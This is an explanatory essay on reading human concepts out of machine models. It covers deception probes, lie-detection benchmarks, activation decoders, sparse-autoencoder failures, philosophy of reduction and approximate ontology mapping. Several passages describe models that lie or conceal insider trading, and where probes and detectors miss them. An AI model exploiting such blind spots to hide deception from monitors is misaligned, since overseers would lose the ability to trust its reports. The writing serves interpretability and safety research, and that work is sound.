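Results since then have been mixed. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Heimersheim and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic situations, including one in which a model conceals insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

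*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested four families of language models on five datasets with three probing methods, using typos and rewordings that preserved the statements' meaning. As the wording moved away from what the models had seen in pretraining, the separation between true and false statements collapsed. The probes may be at fault, having fitted something that accompanies truth in familiar prose. But the models themselves may have no stable condition for truth on oddly worded sentences, in which case a better probe would not help.

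*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya et al., 2025) collects 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, in seven datasets that differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. The three detection techniques tested on them systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied. This is worrying because a detector that had learned to notice what an attentive reader with only the transcript would notice would fail in the same places.

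### Decoders that answer questions

A probe answers one question, so researchers have to train a new probe for each question. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, instead trained a decoder, a language model that takes in another model's internal activity and a question in ordinary words, and writes an answer. The decoder is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined.

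Karvonen, Chua, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested such decoders far from their training data. In some tests, the target model had gained new knowledge or a bad tendency through fine-tuning, and the text it was processing did not mention it. The decoders could recover this information even though they had not been trained on activity from fine-tuned models. Training on more varied tasks consistently improved them. On four tasks used to compare them with earlier methods, the best decoders matched or beat the other methods that look inside the model, and on three of these they matched or beat every other method.

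A decoder may, however, answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that methods for describing a model's activations in words could succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the target model's internals. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the decoder's knowledge rather than the target model's. The two models usually have the same knowledge on an ordinary benchmark, so a benchmark rarely separates them. Like the human simulator, such a decoder has learned to work out a plausible answer on its own.

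Good tests therefore use cases where the decoder and the target differ. Recovering fine-tuned knowledge is one such test, because neither the text nor the decoder's general knowledge would supply the answer. It shows that a decoder can read some things from the activity, but not whether the decoder relies on the activity when the text or its general knowledge could also supply the answer.

### Can narrow data fix a concept?

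All of these experiments extend a translation beyond its labelled cases. A group of AI safety researchers, responding to the 2021 report on the vault, asked how far such an extension could go. They imagined an algorithm that takes a predictor and a set of easy cases, labelled without error, and returns a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". It is also guaranteed to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set.

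If such an algorithm exists, researchers can add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the algorithm again, with a new predictor if they need one. They can combine the reporters into one that answers "yes" whenever any of them does. The individual reporters never give a wrong "yes", so the combined reporter doesn't either. If researchers can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next round, the process can stop only when the combined reporter is right about every case.

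The researchers suspected, though they had no formal proof, that no algorithm could meet both guarantees from narrow data, because applying a concept to a strange case often requires deciding what the concept is for. Suppose a plan turns an object into its exact mirror image. Nobody would mind if this happened to a diamond. A dog treated the same way would look healthy and then starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A reporter that correctly calls the diamond safe and the dog unhealthy seems to need some knowledge of what people want from diamonds and dogs, but the labels contained only plain factual answers.

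Critics objected to the steps in between. One pointed out that a process can gain a case in every round without ever reaching all cases. For example, an essay classifier could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end. It would improve forever but never extend beyond essays with trailing blanks. Another critic showed that the safety guarantee is fragile. If a reporter is wrong about one new case in 1,024 and the process adds about half a million cases, the reporter will make around 500 mistakes, and the chance of making none is practically zero.

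Several commenters objected that repetition cannot create information, because a perfect reasoner could infer everything the labelled cases imply in one step, and feeding a reporter's own answers back to it adds no evidence. The researchers agreed, and said they used repetition only to show how much the original labels would have to contain. Another reply was that concepts need not cover every case. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" about the mirror-image dog, and a planner could steer towards situations where the answer is clear. The researchers answered that recognizing which cases are too strange also depends on what people care about.

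The most useful reply for the vault is that two concepts can agree on every labelled case and differ on a new one. The labels in the 1,000 training scenes fit equally well whether a person means the lattice or the picture by "diamond". A reporter that must never give a wrong "yes" has to answer "no" wherever the two meanings disagree. The last row of the table follows this policy by requiring all four variables to be 1 for a "yes". It gives no wrong "yes" in the tampered scenes, but it raises ten false alarms when somebody has only blanked the camera.

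The researchers objected that this reasoning would rule out ordinary learning too, since labelled photographs of cats and dogs never exclude every odd concept that fits them, yet classifiers learn the difference. People also learn each other's concepts from a few examples. But classifiers and people both start with a limited range of candidates. In the vault, a reporter that requires all four variables to be 1 answers "yes" only for the one combination of values that people had already labelled "yes". To answer "yes" in new cases, it needs a shorter list of candidates. If researchers could eliminate the weight rule, for example, the other three rules would also agree on "yes" when somebody has unplugged the weight sensor and the diamond is still there. But the reporter is guaranteed not to give a wrong "yes" only if the right translation is still on the list.

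## Multiple realizability: concepts with many machine counterparts, or none

So far, the search for a translation has mostly been for one condition in the machine model that corresponds to "the diamond is there". But a human concept may correspond to several unrelated conditions, or to none.

*Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 1999) illustrates the simplest kind of reduction with the cooks' rule that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. If we identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, the rule follows from chemistry. Each kitchen word has one chemical counterpart. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that many words, including most of those in psychology and economics, have no such counterpart.

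### The argument against bridge laws

In 1967 Putnam pointed out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can presumably all feel pain, although their nervous systems are very different. Anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find one physical state that all these creatures are in exactly when they are in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts his argument in three lines:

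1. Distinct physical kinds can realize the same mental kind, at least in some cases.
2. If so, that mental kind cannot be identical to any one of those physical kinds.
3. So some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

Fodor (1974) extended the argument to laws. Suppose a science such as economics has a law that every S1 situation brings about an S2 situation. To reduce it in Nagel's way, we need one bridge law linking S1 to a physical kind P1, another linking S2 to a physical kind P2, and a physical law that P1 brings about P2. Fodor's example was Gresham's law, often summarized as "bad money drives out good", which is about monetary exchanges. Some exchanges involve strings of wampum, others dollar bills, and others a signature on a cheque. Fodor reasoned as follows:

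- Monetary exchanges have nothing interesting in common physically.
- So the only physical description that covers all of them is a disjunction, "R1 or R2 or R3...", with one entry for each way of exchanging money.
- Laws connect kinds, and no physical law mentions this disjunction, so it is not a physical kind.
- "Something is a monetary exchange if and only if it is R1 or R2 or R3..." may therefore be true, but it is not a law, and Gresham's law does not reduce to physics.

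Fodor accepted that every particular monetary exchange is a physical event, and denied only that the economist's classification of these exchanges matches any of the physicist's.

### Disjunctive kinds and jade

Jaegwon Kim turned this reasoning into a dilemma in 1992. Suppose the laws of nature guarantee that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in state N1, N2 or N3. If this disjunction is projectible, meaning that we can expect regularities observed in some of its cases to hold in the others, it can figure in laws, and there is a bridge law after all. If it isn't, pain is not projectible either, since it covers exactly the same cases, and there would be no laws of pain to reduce.

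Kim's example of a term that fails this test is "jade", which refers to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If someone examines a thousand pieces of jade and all of them are green, but every piece is jadeite, this gives us no reason to expect nephrite to be green.

Fodor replied in 1997 that pain differs from jade because nothing could be jade without being jadeite or nephrite, whereas there could always be another kind of creature whose pain has a different physical basis. He thought that very different physical states support the same psychological regularities, and admitted that he did not know why.

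Elliott Sober defended disjunctive laws in 1999. If physical laws guarantee that R1 and R2 each lead to some result, they also guarantee that anything that is R1 or R2 leads to it. Sober thought that Fodor needed a better reason for refusing to call the combined statement a law. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists him among the critics who deny that a reduction has to match up kinds.

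### Reducing one case at a time

Lewis and Kim also suggested reducing a concept separately for each group in which it has a single realizer. "Pain in humans" might correspond to the firing of C-fibres, and "pain in octopuses" to the firing of another kind of nerve fibre. Each narrower concept would have its own bridge law.

Esfeld and colleagues object that "pain in humans" does not belong to the original theory, which was about pain, and that such narrow concepts leave out what all pains have in common. Kim accepted this consequence and concluded that a property with such varied realizers is "unfit to figure in laws" and has been eliminated as a scientific property. Esfeld and colleagues prefer to divide the concept using the original theory's own terms. If two realizers differ physically, they should also differ in some of their effects, and each difference in effects can define a subtype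 of pain that matches one realizer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more radical possibility, in which a single nervous system realizes the same mental kind through different states at different times. If a neural network did this from one input to the next, a separate bridge law for each species or model would not be enough. The reporter would have to identify the context before choosing a bridge law.

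Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor supposed. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design differ physically but pull corks in the same way, so they shouldn't count as two realizers. A corkscrew with a pair of levers and one that the user pulls directly do count, because they work differently. Similarly, two patterns of activity in a network shouldn't count as separate realizers of a concept if they differ in many numbers but affect everything later in the network in the same way.

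The bridge law E = (3/2)kT relates temperature to the mean kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, but it does not hold for everything that has a temperature. In a crystal, quantum mechanics keeps the atoms moving even at absolute zero. This motion is especially energetic in diamond, because its atoms are light and tightly bound. According to Debye's standard model of crystals, a carbon atom in a diamond at 300 kelvin has almost three times the mean kinetic energy that the bridge law predicts, so applying the law to that energy would give a temperature above 800 kelvin. An evacuated oven also has a temperature, because heat radiation fills it, but it contains no molecules for the law to describe.

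We could write a disjunctive bridge law with one rule for gases, another for crystals and another for radiation. But physicists have a single definition that covers all of them:

1/T = dS/dU (at constant volume).

Here U is the total energy of the system, and S is its entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with its overall state. The realizers have no obvious common feature when we describe how their particles move, but they have one when we count arrangements. Similarly, a messy list of realizers in a machine model may mean only that researchers haven't yet found the right variable.

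### Answering from a list of realizers

The debate between Fodor, Kim and Sober is about laws, but someone who asks a machine a question mostly needs a truth condition, and a disjunction can be one. Suppose the predictor has separate variables for a diamond lattice on the pedestal (R1), on the floor (R2) and in the cleaning box (R3), but none for "somewhere inside the walls". A reporter can answer "yes" to "is the diamond in the vault?" whenever any of the three variables is 1, and every "yes" will be right according to the machine's model.

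The trouble begins when a guard puts the diamond in his pocket and stays in the vault. The predictor represents this with another variable, R4, which nobody has listed, so the reporter answers "no". Let b be the proportion of new scenes in which the true answer is "yes", and q the proportion of those in which the concept is realized only by R4. The reporter is then wrong in a proportion bq of all scenes. The proportion of its "no" answers that are wrong is

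bq / (bq + 1 − b).

| Question | b | q | All answers that are correct | True "yes" cases missed | "No" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | 90% | 10% | 91% | 10% | 47% |
| Is the diamond in the vault? (more thefts) | 50% | 10% | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| Is somebody tampering with the camera? | 0.1% | 50% | 99.95% | 50% | 0.05% |

In the first row, almost half of the alarms are false. The last row is more dangerous. Its listed realizers are three known ways to tamper with a camera, and R4 is a new one. The reporter misses half of the tampering even though 99.95% of its answers are right.

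Researchers can estimate q if they record which realizer was present in each labelled "yes" case. By a method Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised, the probability that the next case involves an unlisted realizer is roughly the proportion of cases whose realizer has appeared only once. If 200 of 300 diamonds were on the pedestal, 99 in the cleaning box and one on the floor, the estimate is 1 in 300. The estimate holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the labelled ones, so it doesn't apply to a thief who knows the list and will choose something that isn't on it.

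If researchers keep the human theory's description of the role, as Lewis's method requires, they can recognize R4 by checking whether it starts when the guard picks up the stone, persists when he stands still, and ends when he leaves. A reporter that has only the list of realizers cannot make these checks. At best, it can answer "unknown" when none of the listed realizers is present but the machine model is in a state unlike those in the labelled "no" cases.

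Jade raises another difficulty, which affects even correct answers. Suppose researchers add R4 to the list, so the reporter correctly answers "yes" when the diamond is in the guard's pocket. The owner has learned from years of keeping diamonds on pedestals that a diamond in the vault at noon is still there in the evening. The owner therefore concludes from the "yes" that this diamond will be there too, which is false because the guard goes home at five with the diamond.

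### When one state fits several concepts

A translation can assign the same answer to many machine states, but it cannot assign two answers to one state. David Hull argued in the 1970s that genetics contains both many-to-one and one-to-many relations. Mendelian genetics, the theory of inheritance that began with Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas, calls a trait dominant if one copy of a gene variant is enough to produce it, and recessive if it takes two. Hull held that many different molecular mechanisms can make a trait dominant, and that a single molecular mechanism can correspond to different Mendelian terms.

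The gene variant behind sickle-cell disease, for example, usually causes severe anaemia only in people with two copies, so the disease is recessive. But one copy gives considerable protection against severe malaria, so the protection is dominant. People with one copy also make both normal and altered haemoglobin, which geneticists call codominance. A bridge law linking this stretch of DNA to "dominant" or to "recessive" would therefore be wrong for some traits.

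The mismatch disappears if the molecular description also includes which trait we are asking about and what else is happening in the body. Hull's critics made a similar point, but the resulting bridge laws are far longer than Nagel's. Hüttemann and Love describe how comparing genetics with a refined version of Nagel's model led philosophers of biology to a consensus against reduction, which later broke up into many views about explanation.

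The small vault has the same problem when the owner asks whether *her* diamond is on the pedestal, since m1 stays at 1 if a thief swaps in another diamond. A richer predictor might also track where each stone came from, and a reporter that read both variables could answer her. If nothing in the predictor records the stone's history, no translation of its variables can answer her question.

### Features that split and features that go missing

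Researchers who look for concepts in language models often use sparse autoencoders, which let them observe some of these mismatches directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activity x of one layer of a language model. It turns x into a much longer list of numbers f, called latents, and then reconstructs x from them:

x ≈ Wf + b.

Each column of W is one latent's direction in the layer's activity. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the use of many latents at once, so only a few dozen of the thousands available are active on a typical word. Researchers label a latent, for example as "mathematics", by looking at the text that activates it. According to *C2R* (2026), each latent ideally corresponds to exactly one meaningful feature.

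Early work found that a human concept often doesn't match a single latent. When researchers trained a larger autoencoder, a latent that responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. This kind of splitting is harmless if people can recognize the parts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a worse case, from a task in which the model completes a sentence involving two names ("Kristi gave it to"). The order of the names has only two possible values, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more latents, each of which responded to a small group of sentences with nothing clear in common. Latents found with different random starting points or different training data resembled each other more than chance would predict, which suggests that overfitting doesn't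 fully explain the splitting.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a kind of splitting that is easier to miss. One latent in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the proportion of its detections that are correct with the proportion of S-words it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Removing that latent made the model much less able to give the word's first letter, but it made no significant difference if they first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction.

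They call this feature absorption, and showed its cause in a simple experiment. They generated artificial activity from four features and trained an autoencoder with four latents on it. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only together with a more common one, as "short" occurs only together with "starts with S". The latent for the common feature no longer activated when the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent reconstructed both. The training objective rewards this because it favors using fewer active latents.

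Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. They believe their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where one other latent clearly takes over.

For a questioner, "short" is a case of R4. Someone who used the S-latent as a bridge law would get mostly correct answers, with unexplained gaps. A latent that seemed to detect deception might miss some cases in the same way, because a more specific latent for one kind of deception had absorbed them.

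These gaps come from the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on labelled words, and these detected first letters better than the autoencoders' latents did. The network therefore had a single direction for "starts with S". But finding it this way requires labels, and researchers use autoencoders partly to avoid needing them.

### No canonical list of features

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that don't break down further.

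"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller autoencoders were complete by adding latents from larger ones and checking whether reconstruction improved. It used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information.

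Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of a large one's 49,152 latents to find out whether latents break down further. The new autoencoder represented each latent using about four of its own 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into ones for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. When given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the breakdown explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many latents may contain something the parts leave out.

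When a small and a large autoencoder describe the same network, the relation between their latents can be many-to-many, as in Hull's genetics. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because it then needs only one active latent per object. The small autoencoder represents "blue" with one latent and "blue square" with two. The large one has three latents for "blue", one for each shape, and a single latent for "blue square".

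How many realizers a concept has depends partly on which description researchers choose, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. *C2R* proposes a partial remedy. It attributes splitting and absorption to standard training's measuring sparsity one input at a time, and adds a term that encourages consistent use of latents across a batch of inputs. In its experiments, this significantly reduced both problems without worsening reconstruction. It does not settle whether a canonical set of features exists.

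### Concepts without a counterpart

A failed search doesn't show that a network lacks a concept. A search for "make sure" in the smallest autoencoder, for example, would have found nothing. But some concepts may really be missing on one side. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines each have concepts the other lacks. They also expect that most concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on close inspection.

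Their best evidence comes from games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. Other researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had all won world titles. So at least some machine concepts are new to people but learnable.

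Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such concepts. They concede that a long description in existing words might do instead, but it would be cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. "House" is useful partly because it gives us "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new word also guards against wishful thinking. In 2017 researchers found a network unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Calling m2 "the diamond variable" would be a mistake for the same reason.

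Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, teach a language model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary and adjusting only the numbers that represent it, until prompts containing the word produce the desired kind of response. They tested this on seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, with the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, though only 36% for long answers.

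They then asked the model what the new words meant, used a stronger model to summarize its answers, and put the summary into the prompt in place of the word. The summaries closed 83% of the gap on average, so the model could often describe a word it had learned only from examples. One-word synonyms closed only 39%, even when the researchers chose the best one for each concept.

Some synonyms made no sense to people, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For the word that meant "single-sentence", one of the model's suggestions was "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. People who question a model in ordinary English therefore risk being misled, because a familiar word may have a use inside the model that no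 human speaker would guess.

The same study also taught the model a new word for responses to which a stronger model would assign higher probability, a concept with no ordinary name. With the new word, 67% of responses met this standard, compared with 28% when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead.

These experiments measure whether a word changes what a model writes, not whether the model uses the word truthfully to describe the world. A new word learned from examples is no more precise than the examples, so it can be as ambiguous as a reporter trained only on easy scenes.

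Coining words for the machine's concepts avoids this problem because the person learns those concepts. A grandmaster can test a new chess concept by playing with it, but the vault's owner has no equally good test. She might learn the word for the predictor's concept of some vault state well enough to forecast the footage, and still not know whether her diamond is there when the vault is in that state.

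## Approximate reduction and how to measure its error

Nagel wanted the laws of the old theory to follow from the new one, but in physics they rarely do. Galileo's law gives a body falling near the ground a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so it grows slightly as the body falls. The two theories contradict each other, so if Newton's is true, Galileo's law does not follow from it. For a stone dropped from 100 metres, the acceleration changes by only about 0.003% on the way down, but 400 kilometres up, gravity is 11% weaker than on the ground.

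Everyday beliefs about diamonds are hardly more exact than Galileo's law, so even when a human concept has a counterpart in a machine, the match will usually be approximate. We then need to know how large the error is and in which cases it occurs.

### Deriving a corrected theory

In the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner's 1967 account of reduction, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the corrected version to predict better than the old theory in almost all cases, to show why the old theory went wrong and why it worked as well as it did, and to be strongly analogous to the old theory.

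Clifford Hooker gave a similar schema in 1981:

- The new theory, together with limiting conditions, entails an image theory.
- The image theory resembles the old theory closely enough to justify calling the old theory reduced.

The limiting conditions restrict the new theory to cases like those the old theory covered, such as low speeds. Schaffner wrote the corrected theory in the old theory's vocabulary, while Hooker wrote his in the new theory's vocabulary and claimed that he therefore needed no bridge laws.

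Rosaler (2013), in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics*, describes a later version of Nagel's model that uses both steps in turn. In the derivation of the gas law, the image is the equation pV = (2/3)NE, which mentions only molecules. The bridge law E = (3/2)kT then turns it into pV = NkT, a law about temperature that physicists can compare with the original gas law.

Hooker and the New Wave reductionists who followed him placed reductions on a scale from smooth to bumpy. At the smooth end, the image of the old theory built within the new one matches the old theory exactly, the derivation uses no false assumptions, and the old theory's terms refer to the same things as their counterparts in the new theory. At the bumpy end, the image resembles the old theory so weakly that scientists drop the old theory's ontology, as chemists dropped phlogiston.

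Ronald Endicott objected to this account on the grounds that bumpy cases are replacements, so they don't show how one theory reduces to another, and that smooth cases repeat Nagel's model in different words. His objection about smooth cases seems right as far as bridge laws are concerned. We can't judge whether pV = (2/3)NE resembles pV = NkT without first pairing E with T, so comparing the theories requires a bridge law. But the scale is still useful, because most human concepts probably fall between its ends, and there we need to know how good the resemblance is.

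"Strong analogy" is too vague to tell us. Physicists often replace it with a limit.

### Newton's formula and its range

Thomas Nickles distinguished two kinds of reduction in 1973. One is Nagel's, which explains one theory by another that describes the same things at a different level. The other recovers an old theory from its successor by a mathematical operation, such as letting some quantity shrink to zero, and shows why the old theory succeeded. Nickles required the operation to make physical sense. Physicists usually describe this second kind in the opposite direction, saying that relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds.

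Kinetic energy is a simple example. Newton's formula for a body of mass m and speed v is ½mv². In special relativity, the body's total energy is γmc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Subtracting the energy mc² that the body has at rest leaves a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc². Expanding γ as a series gives

(γ − 1)mc² = ½mv² + (3/8)mv⁴/c² + ...

Newton's formula is the first term, and everything after it is error.

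| Speed | Newton | Relativity | Newton's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.005mc² | 0.00504mc² | 0.8% |
| 0.3c | 0.045mc² | 0.0483mc² | 7% |
| 0.5c | 0.125mc² | 0.155mc² | 19% |
| 0.8c | 0.32mc² | 0.667mc² | 52% |

We can therefore judge "kinetic energy is ½mv²" right or wrong as a bridge law only when we add a tolerance and a domain. With a tolerance of 1%, the formula holds up to speeds of about 0.115c, and with a tolerance of 10%, up to about 0.36c.

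The limit by itself gives neither number. Rosaler points out that physicists often let c go to infinity, although c is a constant. Letting v/c go to zero makes more physical sense, but taken literally it describes a world in which nothing moves, so every kinetic energy is zero. Physicists actually use the approximation for small v/c, so they still have to decide how small is small enough.

Whether the approximation is good enough also depends on the question. Suppose two people walk past each other at a relative speed of 5 miles per hour. This is far below any speed limit we would set for using the Newtonian formula for kinetic energy, and they will agree about the time on a nearby clock. But in relativity, their disagreement about which distant events are happening now grows with distance. For events in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the disagreement is almost a week.

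Small errors can also add up. Rosaler's example is the force between two current-carrying wires. The electrons drift at well under a metre per second, but in their frame of reference, relativistic contraction changes the density of charge in the other wire and produces an electric force. The effect is minuscule for one electron but easy to detect for 10²³. A machine's answer about a crowd or an economy could go wrong in the same way, even if its translation of each person's state is nearly perfect.

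Thermodynamics describes boiling as a sudden jump in quantities such as density. In statistical mechanics, these quantities change continuously in any finite system, and the jump appears only in the limit of infinitely many molecules. Robert Batterman argues that reduction fails in such cases. Many philosophers reply that large finite systems already behave in approximately the same way, which seems sufficient for any real kettle. Anyone who asks whether a kettle has boiled then needs a cut-off on a very steep curve, and a few cases will fall too close to it for a clear answer.

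### Error bounds with a time limit

A translation can be accurate today and still lead to a wrong forecast. Rosaler's own account, dynamical-systems reduction, addresses this by comparing how two models of the same system change over time. Each model has a set of possible states and a rule, D, that gives the state after a time t. A bridge map B turns every state of the lower-level model (here, the machine model) into a state of the higher-level one (here, the human theory).

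Starting from a machine state x, there are two ways to reach a human description of the future. We can run the machine model for a time t and translate the result, or translate x first and run the human theory for the same time. Reduction requires the two results to stay close:

|B(D_machine(t, x)) − D_human(t, B(x))| < δ

for every x in a domain d and every t from 0 to τ. The tolerance is δ, and τ is how long the guarantee lasts.

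Suppose people believe that an untouched diamond stays exactly where it is, while the predictor's model includes vibrations from a nearby road that shift the diamond by 0.01 mm a day. The bridge map gives the position of the diamond's centre, and the domain is the set of states in which nobody interferes. With a tolerance of 10 mm, the human belief stays within tolerance for 1,000 days. If the discrepancy instead started at 0.01 mm and doubled every day, as errors can in a chaotic system, the belief would stay within tolerance for only ten days.

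Rosaler applies the test to a single particle in quantum mechanics, which has no exact position and momentum. The bridge map assigns the particle's quantum state its average position and average momentum. These averages approximately obey Newton's laws if the state starts out narrowly concentrated in both position and momentum, but only until it spreads out over distances across which the forces vary.

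Further conditions rule out trivial successes. The bridge map must not change with time, because a map that could change might absorb any difference between the two models, and almost any pair would then pass if the lower-level model had enough states. The map must also respect symmetries. For example, if rotating a solution of the higher-level theory gives another solution, something in the lower-level model has to correspond to the rotation. Finally, both models must describe the same system. The equation for a free quantum particle closely resembles the one for the spread of heat, for instance, but neither explains the other. Rosaler presents his conditions as necessary and leaves open whether they are sufficient.

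Reductions of this kind can be chained. If the human theory reduces to a physicist's theory, and that reduces to the machine model, then the human theory also reduces to the machine model. But the chained reduction is guaranteed only for states that lie in both domains, and only for the shorter of the two times. The errors may also accumulate from one step to the next.

### Mapping a new ontology onto an old one

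Rosaler's test starts from a given bridge map. De Blanc proposed a way to compute one for an artificial agent whose goal refers to an ontology it no longer uses. His agent has an old model and a new model, each with a finite number of hidden states, and both use the same actions and sensor readings.

The map, called φ (phi), is a matrix with one column for each new state. The column gives the probability that the new state corresponds to each old state. A second matrix, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, translates from old to new. If the agent translates a state, predicts the effect of an action in the other model and translates back, the result should match the original model's prediction. The sensor readings should match too.

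De Blanc measured mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits someone needs to record outcomes using the wrong probabilities. When the true outcome is certain, this is −log₂ of the probability that the translated prediction gave to that outcome. A computer searches for the two matrices with the smallest total divergence.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best matrix he found maps the two squares at each end to their old counterparts and splits the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The goal translates correctly to the new right end.

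A smaller corridor can be worked by hand. Suppose the agent has no useful sensors and believes in two squares, left and right, but there are really three. The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one. Let the new middle square correspond to the old left square with probability a:

φ = [ 1 a 0 ; 0 1−a 1 ]

For φ⁻¹, let each old square become the new end on its side with probability 0.6 and the middle with probability 0.4, which is close to the best choice. Now test the action "move right" from the old left square. The old model puts the agent on the right with certainty. The translation takes three steps:

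- The old left square becomes the new left square (0.6) or the middle (0.4).
- After the move, the agent is in the middle (0.6) or on the right (0.4).
- Translated back, it is on the old right square with probability 0.4 + 0.6(1 − a).

Moving left from the old right square gives 0.4 + 0.6a in the same way. No other part of the total depends on a.

| a | Loss moving right | Loss moving left | Total |
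|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (middle counts as right) | 0 bits | 1.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.51 bits | 0.51 bits | 1.03 bits |
| 1 (middle counts as left) | 1.32 bits | 0 bits | 1.32 bits |

The best map splits the middle square equally between left and right. If the agent's goal was worth 1 on the right and 0 on the left, standing in the middle is now worth ½. A yes-or-no question can be translated in the same way, by giving 1 to the old states where the answer is "yes" and 0 to the others. When the agent is in the middle, the answer to "is the agent on the right?" is then "yes" with probability ½, which is reasonable because the old ontology had no middle square.

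But in other cases the method cannot decide at all. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, heads or tails up. One action turns it over, and the sensor always shows the cup. The new model also has two states, P and Q, which the action exchanges. Two maps fit equally well:

φ = [ 1 0 ; 0 1 ] or φ = [ 0 1 ; 1 0 ]

P is heads under the first map and tails under the second, and both maps have a loss of exactly zero. An agent that wants heads will aim for P or Q depending on which map its search finds. It will not hedge, because a map that assigns each new state half to heads and half to tails has a loss of four bits. This is Newman's problem again, and the remedy is again outside information, such as one look under the cup.

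De Blanc acknowledged that the method also has practical limits, since the search can stop at a solution that is only locally best and would take too much computation for large models. He also observed that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it. In his corridor, this is roughly true of the old squares, which return to themselves at least 85% of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28% of the time. A question about that square would therefore get a poor answer, while a question about the right end would get an excellent one. The total loss doesn't show this difference.

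### Average error and worst-case error

The theory of approximate causal abstraction offers several ways to measure error. They differ in how much they hide, since a single total can conceal a serious failure. Exact causal abstraction requires the same result whether we translate before or after running the models. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) allows the two results to differ and measures the distance between them. In the basic version, the simpler model is an α-approximate abstraction if the distance is at most α for every allowed intervention in every set of circumstances. When α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

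This is a worst-case measure. If researchers know how probable the various circumstances are, Beckers and colleagues also allow them to use the average distance, or the probability that the distance exceeds some serious level β.

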